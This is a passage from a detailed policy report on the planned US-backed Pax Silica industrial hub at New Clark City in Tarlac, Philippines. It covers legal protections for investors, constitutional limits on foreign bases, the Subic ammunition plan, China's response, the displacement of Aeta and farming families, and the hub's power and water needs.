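These protections have conditions. Fraport, a German investor in the Manila airport terminal, brought a treaty claim after the takeover. A tribunal dismissed it in 2014 because Fraport had broken Philippine limits on foreign control when it made the investment. Tenants at the hub would therefore need a valid lease under Philippine law before a treaty could protect them, so the land's unsettled status is a problem for investors too.

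Political-risk insurance is quicker to arrange. The US International Development Finance Corporation sells cover against expropriation and some breaches of contract. Insurance pays the investor without giving anyone immunity, and the US government can then pursue the claim with the Philippine government.

#### A commercial court

Dubai's International Financial Centre has its own civil and commercial law based on common law, with English-speaking courts and foreign judges. The criminal law of the United Arab Emirates still applies there. The centre is probably the closest working model for what Helberg seems to want, but the Emirates amended their constitution to make it possible.

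The Philippines could copy only part of it. Its constitution puts all courts under the Supreme Court and requires judges to be Filipino citizens, and lower-court judges must belong to the Philippine bar. The Supreme Court already assigns some trial courts to commercial cases, so it could give one in Tarlac more judges and strict deadlines. This would help reduce delays, and local suppliers could use the court too.

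Pacific Forum suggests that the BCDA use its power to build and run infrastructure to address Washington's security concerns. The agency could give the hub its own controlled utilities and adopt cybersecurity rules that American officials have vetted. This would help protect designs and equipment without changing which courts have jurisdiction.

#### The experience of Próspera

Próspera, a privately run zone on a Honduran island, shows the risk of granting more legal autonomy. A special Honduran law allowed it to have its own commercial rules and arbitration centre. A new government campaigned against the zones, Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court later ruled the zones unconstitutional. The investors brought a treaty claim for almost $11 billion, about a third of the country's annual output.

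Brimen, the zone's founder, draws a more favourable lesson in *America's Forward Operating Bases*, which says that Próspera is "alive and well" and presents it as a prototype for the American plan. He has an obvious interest in promoting the model, though the zone's survival does suggest that treaty protection has some value. But the new government had campaigned against the zone's special legal status, and a Philippine government elected in 2028 could likewise oppose an American-law zone in Tarlac.

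## Is the hub a return of the American bases, and where does China come in?

As planned, the hub would be an industrial estate without American troops, which makes it very different from the bases the United States kept in the Philippines until 1992. But it would put the US government back on part of the old Clark reservation, possibly for 99 years, the same term set in the original 1947 bases agreement. Washington treats Pax Silica as a matter of national security as well as trade, so people have reason to ask who would use the site and for what.

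### Why 99 years is a sensitive number

President Manuel Roxas and the US ambassador, Paul McNutt, signed the bases agreement on 14 March 1947, eight months after Philippine independence. Article XXIX of the *Agreement Concerning Military Bases* (1947) set a term of 99 years, which would have ended in 2046. The preamble grants the land "free of rent". The United States kept 23 installations, including Clark Air Base and the naval base at Subic Bay, and had full jurisdiction over them, according to Country Studies.

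The two governments agreed in a 1959 memorandum to cut the agreement's term to 25 years, according to the text from the Office of the President of the Philippines. They made the change seven years later in an exchange of letters, the Supreme Court E-Library's *Exchange of Notes Constituting an Agreement Amending Article XXIX* (1966). The 25 years would run from 16 September 1966, and after that either side could end the agreement with a year's notice.

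The agreement's end date was disputed, though many accounts say it simply expired in 1991. The Pentagon read the notice clause to mean that US forces could stay until September 1992. President Corazon Aquino said foreign bases would need a newly ratified pact by 16 September 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

The governments signed a new treaty three weeks before that date. It would have let the US Navy use Subic for ten more years, and the Philippines would have received $203 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Signs New Pact to Extend Base Lease* (1991). On 16 September the Senate rejected it by 12 votes to 11. Aquino reported the count the same day in a letter from Malacañan Palace (1991) to US Senator Robert Dole. She had campaigned for the treaty and told Dole she was confident that a referendum would reverse the result, but the referendum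 never took place.

The treaty needed 16 votes, two-thirds of the Senate, and fell five short. Senator Rene Saguisag, who voted against it, called the issue "a question of respect, not of money", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Building US-Philippine Ties On More Than Military Bases*. Simbulan (2018), in *The Historic Senate Vote of 16 September 1991*, credits a broad anti-nuclear and anti-bases movement with winning over a traditionally pro-American Senate. He worked there at the time and sympathises with that movement.

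Chester Cabalza, who runs a think tank in Manila, told Radio Free Asia that the hub has symbolic value as a "historic reversal" of the American retreat. The historical claim is only partly right, because the Senate's vote on the treaty decided the future of Subic, not Clark. The United States had already agreed, after the eruptions of Mount Pinatubo, to leave Clark by 1992, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that July. The land where the hub is planned would therefore no longer have been part of an American base even if the Senate had approved the treaty.

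The 1947 terms were also almost the opposite of what officials now describe. They let the United States "garrison and control" the bases and install any type of weapon. They barred ordinary businesses from opening there, and commercial companies could use a base only to help develop or maintain it for defence. The hub would house many businesses and, on current plans, have no garrison. Both arrangements involve a large site held by the US government, free use of the land (for two years in the hub's case) and a figure of 99 years.

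### What the constitution forbids

Filipinos wrote the present constitution in 1986, while the bases were still open. Article XVIII, section 25, which Bulatlat quotes in full, has required a treaty for "foreign military bases, troops, or facilities" since the bases agreement ended in 1991. The Senate must approve the treaty, and the other country must recognise it as one. Congress can also demand a referendum.

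American forces have nevertheless returned. The Senate approved the Visiting Forces Agreement, which sets the rules for visiting American troops, by 18 votes to 5 in May 1999, according to the Inquirer's *What Went Before*. The Enhanced Defense Cooperation Agreement (EDCA) followed on 28 April 2014. It gives US forces access to "Agreed Locations", mostly on Philippine bases, where they can build facilities, store equipment and rotate troops, but not station them permanently. Washington first asked for eight sites, including the former bases at Clark and Subic, according to Kimura's *The Long and Winding Road*, a history of the bases negotiations. The nine sites the governments had agreed on by 2023 do not include Clark, Subic or New Clark City.

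EDCA never went to the Senate. Opponents sued, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2016. When they asked the court to reconsider, Chief Justice Maria Lourdes Sereno explained the reasoning again in *Saguisag v. Ochoa* (2016). She wrote that the ban covers the initial entry of foreign forces. Once a treaty has let them in, later arrangements that carry out that treaty do not need a separate treaty. EDCA only implemented the Visiting Forces Agreement and the 1951 Mutual Defense Treaty, so the president could sign it alone.

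Several justices disagreed. Leonardo-De Castro (2016), in *Dissenting Opinion*, found EDCA contrary to the plain words of section 25 and cited a November 2015 Senate resolution that also insisted on the Senate's consent. In a Philippine Senate press release, Senator Miriam Defensor Santiago objected that the court had waived the constitution's own tests. EDCA was not a treaty, the Senate had not approved it, and the United States did not recognise the Visiting Forces Agreement as a treaty.

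The ruling makes section 25 a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The government added four locations to EDCA in 2023 without a Senate vote. A future president could try to add part of New Clark City in the same way, although EDCA requires Manila to provide each site through the Philippine armed forces, and the city's landlord, the BCDA, is a civilian agency.

### What would bring the hub under the rule?

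The Supreme Court has not ruled on an industrial estate that a foreign government leases, so the answers below are interpretations of section 25 and the EDCA decision. The middle rows are the least certain.

| What happens at the hub | Does section 25 apply? |
|---|---|
| American troops live there or rotate through | Yes |
| US forces store weapons, fuel or equipment | Yes |
| American soldiers guard the site | Yes, because they are troops |
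| A US military agency rents a laboratory | Probably |
| The Pentagon owns or controls a weapons plant | Probably |
| A private company makes weapons parts and sells them to US forces | Probably not |
| A tenant makes ordinary chips that later go into weapons | No |
| Private Philippine guards patrol the site | No |

Weapons production is the hardest case because section 25 does not mention it. The section covers foreign military facilities, and a private factory does not become one just because an army buys its products. Otherwise, the American chip plants already in the country could need a treaty. But the plan for the US government to be master lessee weakens this argument. If the US government held the land, chose an arms maker as a tenant and bought most of its output, opponents could reasonably argue that the plant was in effect a foreign military facility.

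Security is easier to settle. Philippine guards and police would raise no constitutional problem. Armed American contractors would be a harder case because they are not troops but might do the same work. The governments could avoid that dispute by agreeing that only Philippine personnel may guard the hub.

Under the Investors' Lease Act, turning a warehouse into an arms depot would end the lease. But the Act may not cover the US government, so the hub's lease should itself ban military use. To make Bingcang's description of the hub as "commercial" legally binding, the lease could exclude foreign forces, weapons storage and weapons production, give Philippine officials a right to inspect, and let the BCDA end the lease after a breach.

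### Is it a commercial project or a military supply chain?

Cathleen De Guzman, who leads a network opposed to Pax Silica, says the country is "being dragged into the wars between capitalist countries" (Le, 2026, *Trump’s Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project*). Protesters often oppose the hub and American defence deals together. They marched against both at a rally in Manila on 4 July (Beltran, 2026, *Philippines’ Pax Silica AI hub plan slammed for mineral ‘plunder’*).

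In *Bankrolling American Empire in the Philippines*, Hartung (2026) makes the related argument that Subic is "back in play" in an American military expansion that private capital is helping to finance. He names Cerberus, an investment firm with ties to the Trump administration. The Subic case is evidence that investment and military planning can overlap in Luzon, but it is not evidence about the hub. Hartung also writes that the Philippine Congress rejected the bases treaty in June 1991, but it was the Senate that rejected it, in September of that year.

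Marcos rejects the view that the hub has a military purpose. He told foreign correspondents in August that the country's interest was "purely practical" and that the disputes in the South China Sea "simply did not enter into that discussion", Radio Free Asia reported. He denied that Manila was distancing itself from China and said it would take good investment from anywhere.

American officials also describe the hub as a place for private manufacturers. But Washington has never presented Pax Silica as only commercial. The initiative links economic security with national security, according to the Daily Tribune's *US, Philippines plan 4,000-acre economic zone to boost supply chains*. Pentagon contractors that must avoid minerals from non-allied countries could buy from a refinery in Tarlac. Pacific Forum, in the title of its comparison of the two governments' plans, calls Pax Silica the "economic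 anchor" of the alliance.

Both descriptions can be true. A commercial refinery can sell nickel to a car maker and to a missile maker, and its owner may not know where all the metal goes. The critics are right that the hub would strengthen American supply chains with military uses, but they have not shown that anyone plans to make weapons or station forces there.

#### Could it become a target?

Under the laws of war, a factory is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A plant that packages chips for data centres would not normally qualify, but one that made guidance parts for missiles might.

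In a war with China, the military sites near the hub would probably matter more than the hub's products. Basa Air Base, an EDCA site, is in the next province, and American troops have trained at the Crow Valley firing range in Tarlac, the hub's own province. The fuel pipeline under study would serve both Basa and New Clark City. An enemy trying to ground aircraft at Basa might attack the pipeline or the fuel tanks, which could cut off the hub's fuel even if the hub was not a target.

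The hub would not change America's formal duty to help the Philippines, because the Mutual Defense Treaty already covers an armed attack on Philippine territory, including Tarlac. Large American investments might make Washington more willing to honour the treaty, but they would also give Beijing another reason to see Luzon as part of the American war effort.

### The Subic ammunition plan

The United States does want to make ammunition in the Philippines, but under a separate plan. In June 2025 the appropriations committee of the US House of Representatives told federal agencies to study a "joint ammunition manufacturing and storage facility" at the former Subic naval base, according to the Inquirer's *Teodoro on US-proposed Subic ammo plant*. The committee was worried that the United States had no forward ammunition plant in the Indo-Pacific. Defence Secretary Gilberto Teodoro welcomed the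 idea but said Manila had not received a formal proposal.

Talks on the Subic ammunition hub began within weeks, according to ABS-CBN's *PH starts talks on US ammunition hub in Subic*. Marcos backed the plan as a way for the country "to be able to stand on our own two feet", according to Manila Bulletin's *US ammunitions hub in Subic crucial for PH self-reliance* (2025). At the White House that July, Trump called it "very important" and said that otherwise "we wouldn't have approved it", according to Advocates Philippines' *Trump Highlights Strategic Value Of Planned Subic Ammunition Plant*.

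His word "approved" overstated the project's status. According to the Inquirer, the House committee had ordered only a feasibility study and had not specified the type of ammunition, and it was unclear whether the Philippines would be a partner in the production. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Return of Subic Bay* (2025) nevertheless repeats a description of the project as the world's largest munitions plant. That claim is hard to support when the governments had not yet settled what the plant would make.

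The Daily Tribune (2026) reports that Washington announced plans in March 2026 for an ammunition plant in the Philippines. The plans came through the Partnership for Indo-Pacific Industrial Resilience, a US-led group for defence production. Marcos acknowledged fears that the plant could provoke China but put the country's protection first. The announcement came a month before the hub's, which made the two projects easy to confuse.

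| | The hub | The ammunition plan |
|---|---|---|
| Place | New Clark City, Tarlac | Subic Bay, on the coast to the south-west |
| US-led grouping | Pax Silica | Partnership for Indo-Pacific Industrial Resilience |
| Purpose | Chips, electronics and processed minerals | Ammunition |
| Landlord or local partner | BCDA | Not settled in the 2025 reports |

The two places are both in the Luzon Economic Corridor and would use some of the same roads, ports and fuel lines, but that does not make the hub a weapons project. The ammunition plan comes much closer than the hub to the limits of section 25, especially in its storage half, because an American-controlled depot holding American ammunition would be a foreign military facility by any ordinary reading.

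### The strategic case for the hub

China controls about 60 per cent of the world's rare earth supply and has a near-monopoly on refining, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. It has used that position to pressure Japan and the United States. Washington wants supplies that Beijing cannot cut off, and Seth describes the hub as the flagship of an effort to build "China-free" supply chains for AI.

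The hub would do little directly about rare earths, since Philippine officials talk mainly about nickel and copper. The case for the hub is stronger on nickel, because a refinery in Tarlac with American or Japanese owners would give buyers an alternative to Indonesia's Chinese-owned smelters. The refinery would have to compete with the smelters' lower prices, and an American buyer might need to pay more for a secure supply.

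The hub's location also limits its benefit. The Institute notes that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, and packaging some of them in Luzon would spread the work to another country. But New Clark City is only about 700 kilometres south of Taiwan. A blockade or war around Taiwan could disrupt shipping to both places, so the hub would protect better against Chinese export bans than against a Chinese attack.

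Manila's strategic interest is in giving its allies a greater stake in Philippine security. The Institute argues that once the Philippines became an important part of the supply chain, the United States and its partners would have to protect its sea routes and would become more involved in Manila's dispute with Beijing. Manila could then, it says, use its economic importance to secure firmer defence commitments, as Taiwan has done with its "chip diplomacy".

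This seems optimistic for at least the next decade. Taiwan has leverage because nobody can quickly replace its most advanced plants, while other countries can do the assembly work the Philippines does now. The hub would need to produce something scarce before it changed how much the allies were willing to risk.

The Philippines does need support, though. China claims most of the South China Sea and rejects a 2016 international ruling that its broadest claims have no legal basis. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in Manila in July that China had never threatened the Philippines, according to Xinhua's *China never a security threat to Philippines* (2026). Three months later, Manila summoned the Chinese ambassador for saying that China could easily win a conflict with the Philippines, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes malicious attempts by certain Philippine individuals* (2026) acknowledged.

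More American support may also limit Manila's independence. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top strategist, said before he took office that frontline allies such as the Philippines would have to stop hedging between the United States and China, according to the Lowy Institute. Manila has since welcomed American missile systems and joint drills near Taiwan. The Institute concluded, before the hub, that this support may strengthen Manila against China while reducing its freedom to set its own course. A long lease to Washington would add to both effects.

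### How China has responded

The sharpest Chinese criticism of the hub has come from state media. In *The bill for Manila’s Pax Silica ‘development’ is far from settled*, a September commentary in the state-owned Global Times, Liu (2026) argued that ordinary Filipinos would bear the costs while the country became a "peripheral appendage" to an American bloc. Liu quoted Ge Hongliang, a researcher at a university in southern China, who called Pax Silica an attempt to build a "Silicon Curtain" across the Asia-Pacific. The Chinese military's English-language website reprinted the commentary the next day.

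Ge warns, much as IBON does, that the Philippines will supply minerals while foreigners keep the technology. But China buys most of the country's nickel ore, so Chinese industry already benefits from the role Ge warns against.

In September the foreign ministry objected to reports of a planned Taiwanese office in Cebu, in the central Philippines, according to Xinhua's *China urges Philippines to abide by one-China principle* (2026). In October it accused Philippine ships and aircraft of intruding into areas that China claims, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM spokesperson urges the Philippines to immediately stop infringement and provocations* (2026). Neither statement mentions the hub. State commentary suggests how Beijing wants people to see the project, but it is not a threat of sanctions.

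Cabalza thinks the hub's benefits outweigh its risks, but he accepts that joining Pax Silica could lead China to retaliate with economic pressure. There is a precedent from 2012, when Chinese inspectors held up Philippine bananas during a standoff at Scarborough Shoal and fruit rotted at the ports.

China could do more damage today through what it sells to the Philippines than through what it buys. It supplies about a quarter of the country's imports, including parts and materials for the electronics factories that earn most of its export income. A ban on Philippine nickel ore would be less attractive to Beijing, because Indonesia no longer exports raw ore and Chinese mills have few other large suppliers. The hub's own tenants would probably need Chinese chemicals, components or machinery for years, so Beijing could slow a "China-free" hub by delaying their orders.

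## What would happen to the people who live on the land?

The BCDA expects to move about 200 Aeta, members of an Indigenous people who have lived around Mount Pinatubo for generations. Farming families would also lose fields inside the site, though the agency has not published how many families. It regards both groups as occupants of government land, so it offers them "financial assistance" rather than payment for the land.

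Most of the Aeta facing relocation belong to the Hungey tribe and live in Sapang Kawayan, a riverside hamlet in the town of Capas. They live mainly on the vegetables and root crops they grow. According to Eco (2026), in *Will the new FPIC guidelines fast-track the Pax Silica hub*, BCDA employees visited Mandor Matias in Sitio Binyayan, also in Capas, on 15 July and asked him to sign a paper in return for 30 pesos per square metre. Matias, who is also Aeta, farms about three hectares with his relatives, so a count that treats farmers and Indigenous people as separate groups can easily be wrong.

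### Why the counts differ

Published counts range from 200 to 30,000 people, mostly because they cover different areas. Radio Free Asia's *Residents say Philippines’ Pax Silica Hub will force them off* (2026) gives Bingcang's figure, and *Philippine tribe in limbo over US-led tech hub*, an AFP story reprinted by Times of Suriname, gives AFP's. Bingcang was responding to a much higher estimate from the environmental group Kalikasan in *BCDA assures no farmers will be displaced by Pax Silica Project* (Mitra, 2026). The highest count, 30,000, comes from a former mayor of Capas in *Mayor withholds support for Clark project*.

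| Who gave the figure | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bingcang, September 2026 | about 200 people in 40 households | 10 hectares of the hub site |
| Radio Free Asia, September 2026 | about 200 families | the hamlet of Sapang Kawayan |
| AFP, September 2026 | about 1,000 people | the Aeta Hungey tribe |
| Kalikasan, July 2026 | about 20,000 Aeta | probably all of New Clark City |
| Former Capas mayor, 2010s | 30,000 Aeta and upland farmers | an earlier plan for the city, plus a larger air force gunnery range |

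The three figures from September are consistent. Bingcang's numbers work out to five people per household, so 200 families would be 1,000 people. The hamlet lies partly outside the hub's boundary, so the BCDA is probably counting only the families whose houses are inside it.

Kalikasan's figure probably comes from a 2019 field study by researchers from the University of Glasgow and the University of the Philippines. They estimated that New Clark City as a whole could affect 15,000 farmers and 20,000 Aeta and Abeling, a neighbouring Indigenous group. The city is almost six times the size of the hub, so 20,000 is much too high for the hub alone. In 2019, the mayor of Capas also denied that tens of thousands of people lived on the city's land, according to *Aeta leaders deny displacement by Clark dev't project* (Del Rosario, 2019).

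But more people would probably lose their living than Bingcang counted. Ten hectares shared among 40 households is a quarter of a hectare each, and Matias's family alone farms 12 times that. The 10 hectares may cover the houses and gardens but can hardly include all the fields.

An official census could settle some of this. By early September the BCDA and the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples (NCIP) were updating their records for Sapang Kawayan, according to *Gov't holding census in areas Pax Silica hub may affect* (Zapanta, 2026). The BCDA did not release the results, saying the agencies were still consolidating the figures.

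### Ancestral land and the right to consent

The Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997 (RA 8371) defines ancestral domain as land that an Indigenous community has held since time immemorial, even if war, force or a government project interrupted its occupation. The community's right to the land comes from that occupation, and a Certificate of Ancestral Domain Title only records it.

To get a certificate, a community petitions the NCIP. The community's elders testify under oath, and it submits evidence such as written histories, old maps or photographs of burial grounds. The NCIP then surveys the land, publishes the claim so that others can object, and decides whether to issue the certificate.

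A project on ancestral land needs the community's free, prior and informed consent. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. The agency or developer asks the NCIP to certify the project.
2. NCIP staff visit the site to find out whether it overlaps with an ancestral domain.
3. If it does, the developer must explain the full scope of the project in a language the community understands. The community then decides by its own customs and without outside pressure.
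4. If the community agrees, the two sides sign a memorandum and the NCIP issues the certificate. Only then may a government agency grant a lease.

If the NCIP finds no overlap, it can certify that, and the project needs no consent under this process. The Act separately protects Indigenous people from being relocated without their consent, except where the state uses its power of compulsory purchase.

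#### The missing application

Section 59 of the Act could stop the hub's lease if the Hungey have a pending application for an ancestral title. While such an application is pending, government agencies and state companies, which would include the BCDA, may not grant a new lease on the land.

The tribe says it has a claim to the land. In July 2019 the Inquirer's *New Clark City* reported that the tribe had applied for 18,000 hectares in Capas in 1999, 2014 and May 2019. The NCIP refused to acknowledge the tribe's copy of the 1999 application, and an official at its local office said nobody had claimed the land that New Clark City would use. The tribe filed a complaint in 2018 demanding that officials find the document, but got no result.

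The tribe's leader, Petronila Capiz-Muñoz, has since given earlier dates, telling reporters that the tribe had been applying since 1984 and that the NCIP first endorsed the claim in 1994, according to GMA News' *Fearing for ancestral land, Aetas from Capas urge Pax Silica cancellation*. The NCIP cannot have endorsed the claim that year, because the 1997 Act created the commission. Another body could have, since the environment department was already taking ancestral claims under rules from 1993. The later applications are easier to check, and the NCIP could settle much of the dispute by publishing its register for Capas.

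The size of the tribe's claim is a difficulty because it covers eleven times the area of the hub and more than two-fifths of Capas, so the NCIP would have to settle boundaries with many neighbours. But the Hungey have evidence of long occupation, including burial grounds at the site. Capiz-Muñoz also says her father and grandmother hid an American officer, Captain Alfred Bruce, in a cave there during the Second World War. Bruce led a squadron of Aeta guerrillas from 1942 to 1944.

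#### Does former base land count?

Bingcang told the Senate in August that the Aeta live on government land and hold no title, AFP reported. But the Act protects ancestral land whether or not the community has a certificate. If the NCIP certifies that land managed by another agency is ancestral domain, that agency loses jurisdiction over it under the Act.

The BCDA has a better argument in section 56, which protects property rights that already existed in 1997. The BCDA's founding law is five years older than the Act, so it could argue that section 56 protects its ownership.

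The Aeta could answer with *Cariño v. Insular Government* (1909), in which the US Supreme Court ruled for Mateo Cariño, an Indigenous farmer whose land near Baguio the American colonial government had taken for public and military purposes. The court said judges should presume that land had never been public if people had held it as their own for as long as anyone could remember. On that reasoning, an American military reservation in Tarlac would not automatically have ended Aeta ownership there. But Cariño was one man with a fenced farm and pasture, and the Hungey would need to prove a much larger claim.

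Other Aeta groups in the area have obtained a title. A resolution in the Philippine Senate (2023) describes a 2007 joint management agreement between titled Ayta groups (another spelling of Aeta), the NCIP and the Clark Development Corporation, an arm of the BCDA. In SunStar's *'Like monkeys being driven away'*, Oscar Rivera, who represented the Ayta in that agreement, said of the latest plans, "It feels like we Aetas are being treated like monkeys." He complained that the NCIP had not explained what would happen to homes and livelihoods. A title would strengthen the Hungey's position, but Rivera's experience suggests it would not guarantee them clear answers.

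The NCIP has also revised its rules on consent. Human Rights Watch's *Philippines* (2026), an August release, warned that the new guidelines threaten Indigenous rights. One critic told Eco that the guidelines were "built to cater to corporations" and that any semblance of a right to refuse was gone. Guidelines cannot repeal the Act, so a community could still challenge a lease made without its consent. But a lawsuit would cost money, and in 2019 the Hungey were hoping to raise a legal fund just to pursue their title.

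### What farmers without title can claim

Farmers who are not Indigenous have weaker claims to the land, because long occupation alone would probably not make them owners. In a 2013 case about BCDA land at Fort Bonifacio in Manila, the Supreme Court ruled against the residents of a settlement called Dream Village, some of whom had lived there for decades. The judges held that nobody can acquire registered land simply by occupying it. They also said that the former military land remained public until the BCDA sold it, which is awkward for the agency in Tarlac, where it needs the site to count as private land for a 99-year lease.

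Some families have old papers. A farmer whom *New Clark City* calls Lorna showed reporters a document in which the Americans gave her grandfather the right to farm the land. A right to farm is not ownership, but such papers can help prove how long a family has been there.

Farmers without title to their land may still have claims for their houses, crops and trees. Right-of-way law can compensate them when the government takes land for public works, but it is less clear whether it applies when the land is taken for factories built by private investors. The 1992 urban housing law also requires 30 days' notice, consultation and relocation before officials evict poor residents, but a court would have to decide whether it protects a farming hamlet on the site of a future city.

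In practice, the main offer is the BCDA's assistance of 30 pesos per square metre, or 300,000 pesos (about $4,700) a hectare. Matias would get about 900,000 pesos for the family's three hectares. He refused to sign because he thought signing would make it look as if he had accepted payment.

In 2019, the BCDA called this the government's highest compensation package for people affected by a project. The rate has not changed since, although consumer prices have risen by at least a quarter. The farmers' one-off payment equals about ten weeks of the rent the BCDA forecasts for the same land.

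The BCDA could afford to pay more. At the present rate, compensating farmers for every hectare of the hub would cost 486 million pesos, or less than $9 million. Ten times that would still be under 1 per cent of the initial $10 billion investment. But a higher rate would not satisfy everyone. "Money is temporary; land is forever," one farmer said, according to The Filipino Post's *Manila’s High-Tech Plans Spark Land Rights Battle* (2026). Another, 60-year-old Wilfredo Gutierrez, said farming was the only job he knew.

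### What happened when New Clark City was built

The BCDA has already moved people to build New Clark City. Work on the first phase began in 2017 and included a stadium and other venues for the 2019 Southeast Asian Games. Vince Dizon, then the agency's chairman, assured an Aeta group that the government would not take land by force. Residents asked for roads, schools, water and electricity, and Dizon said people who lost their houses must get compensation and somewhere else to live.

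The BCDA also said that 60 per cent of New Clark City would stay open for upland farming and forest, and that local people would be the first to benefit from its roads. This did not protect fields inside the construction area. *Communities in Transition*, by the mapping project Countermapping PH, found that bulldozers had flattened rice paddies and that the land was off limits for farming.

*New Clark City* describes an Aeta household that moved. Its head, Tito Capitulo, led one of 12 households along the first phase. In 2018 officials told him to relocate to Cutcut village in exchange for 270,000 pesos, and developers planned to turn part of his land into a golf course. His family also learned it might have to move again in five to ten years. Lorna was among the few who refused to sell.

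The best-known dispute came during the Games. On 2 December 2019, Casamira Maniego, an Aeta leader, received a BCDA letter giving her seven days to leave her home. Macaraeg (2019) reported that anyone who refused would lose the right to compensation, and the agency would demolish whatever was still standing. The BCDA wanted the land for a road to Clark airport, but residents rejected the money. Senator Risa Hontiveros called for an inquiry, according to *Hontiveros seeks Senate probe into alleged displacement of Aeta* (Torregoza, 2019).

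The seven-day deadline did not lead to Maniego's removal. She was still living in Sapang Kawayan when Radio Free Asia interviewed her in September 2026. But the deadline helps explain why she distrusts the BCDA's latest letter. "They should just have us killed because we will fight for our land," she said.

#### How many people did the city displace?

Macaraeg writes that the first phase displaced more than 27,500 Aeta. This is almost certainly wrong, because the article gives the area of that phase as 9,450 hectares, which is the area of the whole city. The figure is probably the number of people the full development might eventually affect.

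In 2018 the BCDA said that no ancestral titles lay within the city's "buildable area", according to The Summit Express (2018). In 2019 it made a broader claim, that it had displaced no Aeta families because the area contained no declared ancestral domains. In the same statement, it said it had provided relocation sites for people whose houses were in the way. People like Capitulo were displaced in the ordinary sense of the word, whether or not they held a title.

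Some Aeta supported the project. Del Rosario reported that at a press conference with Bingcang in July 2019, Aeta leaders said they knew of no one in their tribe whom it had displaced. Bingcang said the city employed 300 Aeta, a tenth of its workforce, and the BCDA later put the total at about 500. One woman who planted grass and bougainvillea there said that before this she had no job and gathered vegetables to sell in town. A resident of Kalangitan village told the government's PPP Center that steadier work had improved his life.

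Government agencies released these accounts and had an incentive to choose happy workers, but there is no reason to think the benefits were invented. A family could gain a wage from the construction while its neighbours permanently lost a farm, though many of the jobs were temporary.

It also matters which Aeta the officials consulted. In 2019 the BCDA was holding its talks with an NCIP-accredited group, while the Hungey said nobody had started a formal consent process with them. The BCDA's claim of regular dialogue and the Hungey's complaint could therefore both be true.

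### Consultation and relocation for the hub

The BCDA's account of displacement has changed since July. That month it sent the Hungey a letter warning that the hub "could affect your occupied lands". On 23 July, eight days after the visit to Matias, Bingcang assured the public that the project would not displace any farmers or Indigenous people, Mitra reported. On 21 September he acknowledged that relocation would affect about 200 people, but said they would stay within the same jurisdiction.

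At the Senate hearing on 14 August, officials admitted that they had not completed consultations with the affected communities, Newsbytes.PH reported. Senator Francis Pangilinan had already called for the communities' free, prior and informed consent. They probably could not give it before investors had submitted a development plan. The BCDA rejected AFP's request for boundary maps. Matias found out from social media what the agency wanted his land for, and his village head then confirmed it.

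After the hearing, the BCDA described the census as the start of a longer process in which officials would identify the residents, survey the land with them and review existing agreements before paying any assistance. Bingcang promised that every family would get the "exact support, protection, and opportunities they deserve". This procedure is more careful than a seven-day notice, but it began after BCDA employees had asked at least one farmer to sign.

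Reports differ on where the Aeta would go. Capiz-Muñoz told AFP that BCDA employees had asked the tribe to leave by December and move about 16 kilometres away. The Filipino Post, drawing on Human Rights Watch interviews with 11 residents in October, puts the site about three kilometres away. The agency may have changed the site or offered more than one. Residents say even the nearer site would separate families from the streams they use for drinking and farming. The houses would measure 30 square metres, which Capiz-Muñoz compared to a matchbox.

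The Capas municipal government has welcomed the hub for its long-term economic potential, according to *BCDA, Capas LGU seek balanced approach for Pax Silica*. The BCDA has offered local farmers modern agriculture and livelihood projects within New Clark City. The projects could help if they came with land and water, since most of the residents who object want to keep farming.

Opposition has become more organised. On 31 August, Aeta residents and activist groups launched a "No to Pax Silica" campaign (Magbanua, 2026, *Groups, Aeta community launch anti-Pax Silica network*). In September, police arrested five paralegals and detained nearly 30 other people at a protest outside a business forum on the project. On 16 November, Human Rights Watch warned in *Philippines* (2026) that the hub would displace hundreds of Indigenous people and farmers.

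The December deadline that Capiz-Muñoz reported for families to leave is more than a year before construction is due to start. The BCDA therefore has time to finish the census, publish a map and let the NCIP rule on the tribe's claim before requiring anyone to leave. Capiz-Muñoz has said she will stay even if the developers flatten her house.

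## Can Central Luzon supply the power and water?

Central Luzon could not today supply the 3 gigawatts of electricity and 130 million litres of water a day that the hub would need under the most widely repeated estimate. But the electricity figure is probably far too high for the hub as officials now describe it. It would fit a site full of large data centres, which the BCDA has since ruled out.

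### Where the estimate comes from

*Keeping Up with Pax Silica*, an article by the insurance broker Lockton, attributes the 3-gigawatt figure to Bingcang and the 130-million-litre figure to Teodoro Mendoza, a retired University of the Philippines professor. Lockton does not say what mix of factories and data centres Mendoza assumed. The BCDA's water estimate is lower, at 65 million to 90 million litres a day, according to Asia Electronics Industry's *Pax Silica to Power Philippines' AI Vision*.

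Lockton also cites Mendoza's warning that planned reservoirs would supply only 65 million to 120 million litres a day. That range probably mixes a demand figure with a supply figure. According to the BCDA, the hub would use at least 65 million litres a day, and the first reservoir system would provide 120 million.

The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Gov't vows 'fast, fair' processing for Pax Silica* gives a third water figure of 39 billion litres a year, or about 107 million litres a day. This may be Mendoza's estimate converted to a yearly total, because 130 million litres a day for 300 working days is exactly 39 billion.

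The estimate of the hub's electricity needs has also changed. In June it was "at least 5 gigawatts", which *Pax Silica’s power needs to attract Maharlika, foreign investors* attributed partly to the data centres then expected on the site. The energy department later used an estimate of at least 3 gigawatts, according to Esmael in *DOE explores power solutions for Pax Silica*. The Philippine Daily Inquirer still gave 3 gigawatts in August, in the same article that repeated the BCDA's statement about hyperscale data centres.

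If the hub drew 3 gigawatts without pause, it would use 72 gigawatt-hours a day, or about 26 terawatt-hours a year. That equals about a fifth of the electricity the whole country generated in 2024, which was about 127 terawatt-hours. People sometimes write that the hub needs "3 gigawatts every day", but a gigawatt is already a rate of use, so "every day" is a mistake.

Luzon's demand peaked at about 14 gigawatts in April 2024. Lockton equates 3 gigawatts with 16 per cent of Luzon's grid capacity, which implies a total of nearly 19 gigawatts. Adding 3 gigawatts to the 2024 peak would leave less than 2 gigawatts to cover breakdowns, maintenance and the loss of solar power after dark.

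### What different tenants would use

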